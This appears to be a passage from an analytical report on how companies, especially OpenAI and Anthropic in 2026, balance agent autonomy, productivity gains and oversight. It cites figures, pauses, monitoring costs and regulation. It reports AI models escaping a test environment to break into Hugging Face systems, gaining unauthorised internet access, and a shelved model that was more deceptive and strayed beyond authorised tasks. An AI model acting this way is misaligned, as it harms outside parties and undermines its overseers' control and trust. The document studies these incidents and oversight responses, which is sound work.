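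Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which Fortune reported in November. An average like this can hide a serious danger in rare conditions. Suppose construction zones make up 0.1% of miles, and driverless cars are ten times as likely as people to crash there but 82% less likely everywhere else. If people crash at the same rate on all roads, the cars would still have 81% fewer crashes overall. But construction workers, who are neither Waymo's customers nor its staff, would face a much greater risk.

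The department also acted because the problem had returned after earlier restrictions and corrective measures. It left Waymo free to operate on other streets and will lift the ban once the company shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. In the cost model's terms, the regulator set autonomy to zero for only one class of action.

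Regulators would find this harder with business agents. Waymo needs the state's permission to operate, and police and road workers can see its cars make mistakes. The online shop needs no licence for its agent, and nobody outside the company sees a payment error that an engineer happens to catch in time.

### Whether failures lead companies to cancel agents

Amazon added review after its outage but kept using the technology, and Waymo continued to drive on city streets. There is little direct evidence that failures usually lead companies to cancel their agents.

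The best-known figure on cancellations is a June 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies would cancel more than 40% of projects using AI agents by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. The deadline is still a year away, and judging the forecast will require counting the projects started as well as those cancelled.

If the forecast proves right and companies cancel projects because costs are high or benefits unclear, that would support the view that weak returns delay autonomous deployment. If they cancel because they can't control the risks, that would suggest they expect to bear much of the harm. Gartner also predicted that by 2028 agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions on their own, up from none in 2024. The two predictions are compatible, because a company can cancel four projects out of ten and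 give the other six wider permissions.

Lazzaro describes Salesforce's cut from hundreds of agents to a few. Salesforce was choosing better uses for agents, and the cut doesn't show whether the remaining ones got more or less autonomy. In VentureBeat's August survey, failures that reached customers were common, yet about a third of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents let some changes go live without human review. That share leaves out any organisation that gave up its agents after a failure, so we can't tell from the survey how many did.

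## How AI companies deploy their own agents

AI developers have also kept using agents after serious failures, although they have sometimes stopped work for days or weeks first. They are the best test of whether high returns lead companies to give up oversight. Slow adoption hardly limits them, because their staff have already reorganised their work around agents, as OpenAI's staff have with Codex. They can use their strongest models before anyone else, and a lab whose agents speed up its research can gain on its rivals. Their mistakes can also affect more outsiders than the online shop's, because a research agent that is good at hacking can harm companies that have never dealt with its developer.

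Unlike most companies, however, AI developers employ safety researchers, and journalists and governments watch them closely. A company that nobody is watching might drop a check that Anthropic would keep.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). In the third quarter, engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Both figures measure the amount of code, so they don't show how useful it was or whether anyone would have written it without AI.

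The figures suggest that people read less of the code. If an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024, 45 times as much would be 4,500 lines, which would take more than 11 hours to read at 400 lines an hour. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review work instead of writing it, but they can hardly be reading every line. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic when Claude wrote a smaller share of the code.

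Labs want AI to speed up research, and estimates of the gain get smaller the closer they come to measuring that. Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024, according to The Decoder. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff, their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, the website The State of AI reports. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

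| Comparison | Estimated gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer, third quarter of 2026 against 2024 | More than 45 times | Company figures |
| Code per engineer, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | 8 times | Company figures |
| Staff output with AI against without | About 4 times | Staff poll |
| Speed of research with AI against without | Less than 2 times | Anthropic's judgement in August |
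| Speed of AI progress against Anthropic's historical rate | About 2 times | METR's estimate |

The first two rows may count code differently, since a jump from eight to 45 in one quarter would be remarkable. The last row comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which reports that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

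Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses this figure to measure how much of the work AI performs. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so they may share Claude's blind spots or give it too much credit. But if they often mistook people's projects for Claude's, the February figure would probably not have been below 1%. The growth is therefore probably real, even if the exact share is doubtful.

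The 26% figure is a poor measure of autonomy. Claude led this work under human supervision, and an agent can lead a project while a person approves everything it does. Anthropic measures the oversight of its agents separately. The figure also doesn't show that the projects Claude led were as valuable as the others, since staff may have given it the easier ones.

### The money at stake

A factor of 1.7 matters a great deal in a close race, even though it is much smaller than 45. Over six months, a lab without agents would make six months of progress while a rival with them made about ten. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a lab that gave up agents could lose its whole lead in half a year. However, this compares using agents with not using them at all, and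 a lab that carefully reviewed its agents' work might keep much of the gain.

Anthropic has also committed itself to spending that only rapid growth can pay for. A November securities filing disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). The filing also showed revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million, which the company blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

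Anthropic's commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, and four more quarters of that growth would reduce the figure to less than three years. But growth had slowed from about 144% the quarter before, so another year at 47% is far from certain. Anthropic made the commitments because it expected returns, and they now give it a strong reason to make sure those returns arrive.

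### Unauthorised access during training and testing

In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to systems during testing, after the company accidentally gave them internet access. In September, another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access despite the controls OpenAI had added since July.

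Nobody had deployed these agents to earn money or decided to grant them such wide permissions. A company that decides which actions its agents may take without review assumes that its limits on their permissions will work. In July the limits failed, and part of the harm fell on an outside company.

OpenAI's oversight also had gaps before July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. It has since required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models above a certain level of capability. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks.)

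The scale of research makes such gaps more dangerous. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safety measures, mentions 10,000 agents working on a famous mathematical problem. If each took 1,500 actions a week, like the online shop's agent, they would take 15 million in total. An error that occurs once in 100,000 actions would happen about once every 15 months at the shop and 150 times a week among the 10,000 agents. OpenAI also acknowledges that no person individually checks the huge numbers of actions models take during training.

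### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI first slowed down in August. It could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, so it expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 18 August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

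The second pause followed the September incident. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and strengthened its controls. Its monitoring had detected the model's behaviour within minutes, but staff took hours to stop the work.

OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by November, when Epoch AI tested it on office work.

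OpenAI has since added reviews at earlier stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. According to Lehane (2026) in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI also required an alignment test for Astra before wider use inside the company. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

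OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models it monitors. If an agent uses $100 of computing to do work worth $300, monitoring reduces the gain from $200 to $180, and preventing one disaster could pay for a great deal of monitoring. The same $20 would pay for 12 minutes of a human reviewer's time at $100 an hour. This helps explain why a company with very productive agents might stop having people review individual actions but still spend heavily on oversight.

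### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic was slower than OpenAI to pause. In August, days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic said it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Amodei is prepared to extend it.

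Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

The delay could reduce Anthropic's revenue by about 16% in each later quarter, assuming that all of its growth comes from new models, that the delay sets this growth back six weeks, and that revenue would otherwise keep growing by 47% a quarter. Based on third-quarter revenue, the following quarter's revenue would be about $21 billion instead of $25 billion. The actual loss is probably much smaller, because Anthropic can still sell existing models and improve them in other ways.

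The six-week delay may also do little to slow AI development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start the later training run with better methods.

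The shorter wait could have a larger effect because it applies to every new frontier model. If Anthropic kept this wait in place while AI took over AI research, Lifland estimates that it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate a 37-day delay to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

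Suppose a lab trains a better model every two months. A 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of capability research for about a quarter of the time. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would always keep researchers at least one model behind.

All these estimates depend on an uncertain forecast of how quickly AI will automate research. They also measure only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could prevent serious harm even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later.

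### Holding back a release and holding back a model

A developer can withhold a model from the public while running its own agents on it continuously. Withholding the model prevents customers from misusing it, but doesn't protect anyone from what the agents do inside the company. The table shows these two effects separately.

| Action | Effect on public release | Effect on the company's own use |
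|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Slowed Astra | Stopped some training for two weeks and other work for longer |
| OpenAI's September pause | May have caused delays | Stopped training and evaluation of the most capable models for 11 days |
| OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled the October launch | Not reported |
| Anthropic's paused releases | Delays new frontier models | None required |
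| Anthropic's delayed pretraining | Probably delays the next model | Existing models remain in use |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | None required | Keeps each new frontier model out of capability research for two weeks |

OpenAI's pauses restricted internal work most directly, but they were temporary. The 14-day wait is the only restriction in the table meant to recur with each frontier model, and Anthropic calls it an experiment.

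Internal use also gives agents wide permissions. When OpenAI's staff start using a new model in their ordinary work, it can access the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞. By default, staff who use Codex must now keep its automated review on, and OpenAI monitors all internal use that involves tools.

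Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) bases this on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who told Axios that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some staff think researchers can fix this, while others want to stop training new models. There is also debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

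Anthropic has said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Withholding a model from customers could increase its use in research, because the computing power that would have served them becomes available for the company's own agents. Outsiders would also find it harder to learn what the model can do. The company could then appear cautious to its customers while letting its agents do more and more of its research.

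### Incidents, rules, law and conviction

OpenAI's pauses came mainly from incidents and from a rule it had set itself. In its own statement, the company attributed its August safeguards to the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible hacking ability. It stopped some work immediately after the incident, but it told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy, had committed it to pausing development if a model reached the critical level.

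Such rules depend on a company's willingness to keep them. OpenAI was rewriting its framework when it announced the August pause. Anthropic had also agreed to pause development if its models reached certain capabilities, but it weakened that language in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

The simplest explanation for Anthropic's delay is sincere concern for safety. Amodei attributes the delay to a higher standard of safety, denies that an incident caused it, and writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But he has reasons to present the decision that way. The operating loss is another possible motive, because a company paying too much for computing might want to postpone a training run. But nothing Amodei writes supports this, and many of the computing costs may be fixed by contract.

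Restraint can also bring commercial benefits. Amodei describes recruits who chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and competitors that then took an interest in the same practices. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that OpenAI would have lost more researchers if it had not paused. Investors didn't seem to mind Anthropic's delay either. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites Reuters as reporting that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, though other events may have contributed.

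The law seems to have played a smaller part. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their models gained unauthorised access to other systems during testing. By mid-October, the Commission had questioned them about containment and testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests.

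Since August the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover. For Anthropic, that would be about $2 billion at the third quarter's rate of revenue. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which might cost far more. The prospect of these penalties may have encouraged caution, but neither company has given it as the reason for a pause.

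OpenAI and Anthropic now both ask for binding rules. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wants mandatory national safety requirements. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposes legal limits on how quickly companies can use new models to improve the next ones, but rejects a complete halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable". A rule that applied to every company would keep a cautious one from losing ground to its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic leads others to race by racing itself, however good an example it sets on safety.

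### How the four views fit the record

The developers' record fits better with the view that high returns expand autonomy than with the view that slow returns will delay it. Anthropic handed much more of its research to agents within six months, and neither company has said that it paused because agents were not productive enough. Human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic, as people who expect companies to remove slow checks would predict, but this happened because agents produced so much code and had little to do with disappointing returns.

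However, high returns have not led either company to abandon oversight. Both added safeguards in the second half of 2026, when their agents were more productive than ever. This partly supports the view that careful oversight is profitable, since a lab that loses control of its agents can lose weeks of research and its customers' trust. But that incentive was not enough to make OpenAI monitor all its tool-using training runs before July, and it began doing so only after an incident harmed another company.

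Anthropic's delay will be a harder test of its commitment to safety if competitors release stronger models before pretraining starts in January. Staff with direct knowledge of the unreleased models told Axios that they fear executives will choose profits over safety. If Anthropic extended the delay while losing customers, that would be good evidence against their fear. Starting on time would be harder to interpret, because the company might have met its new standard.
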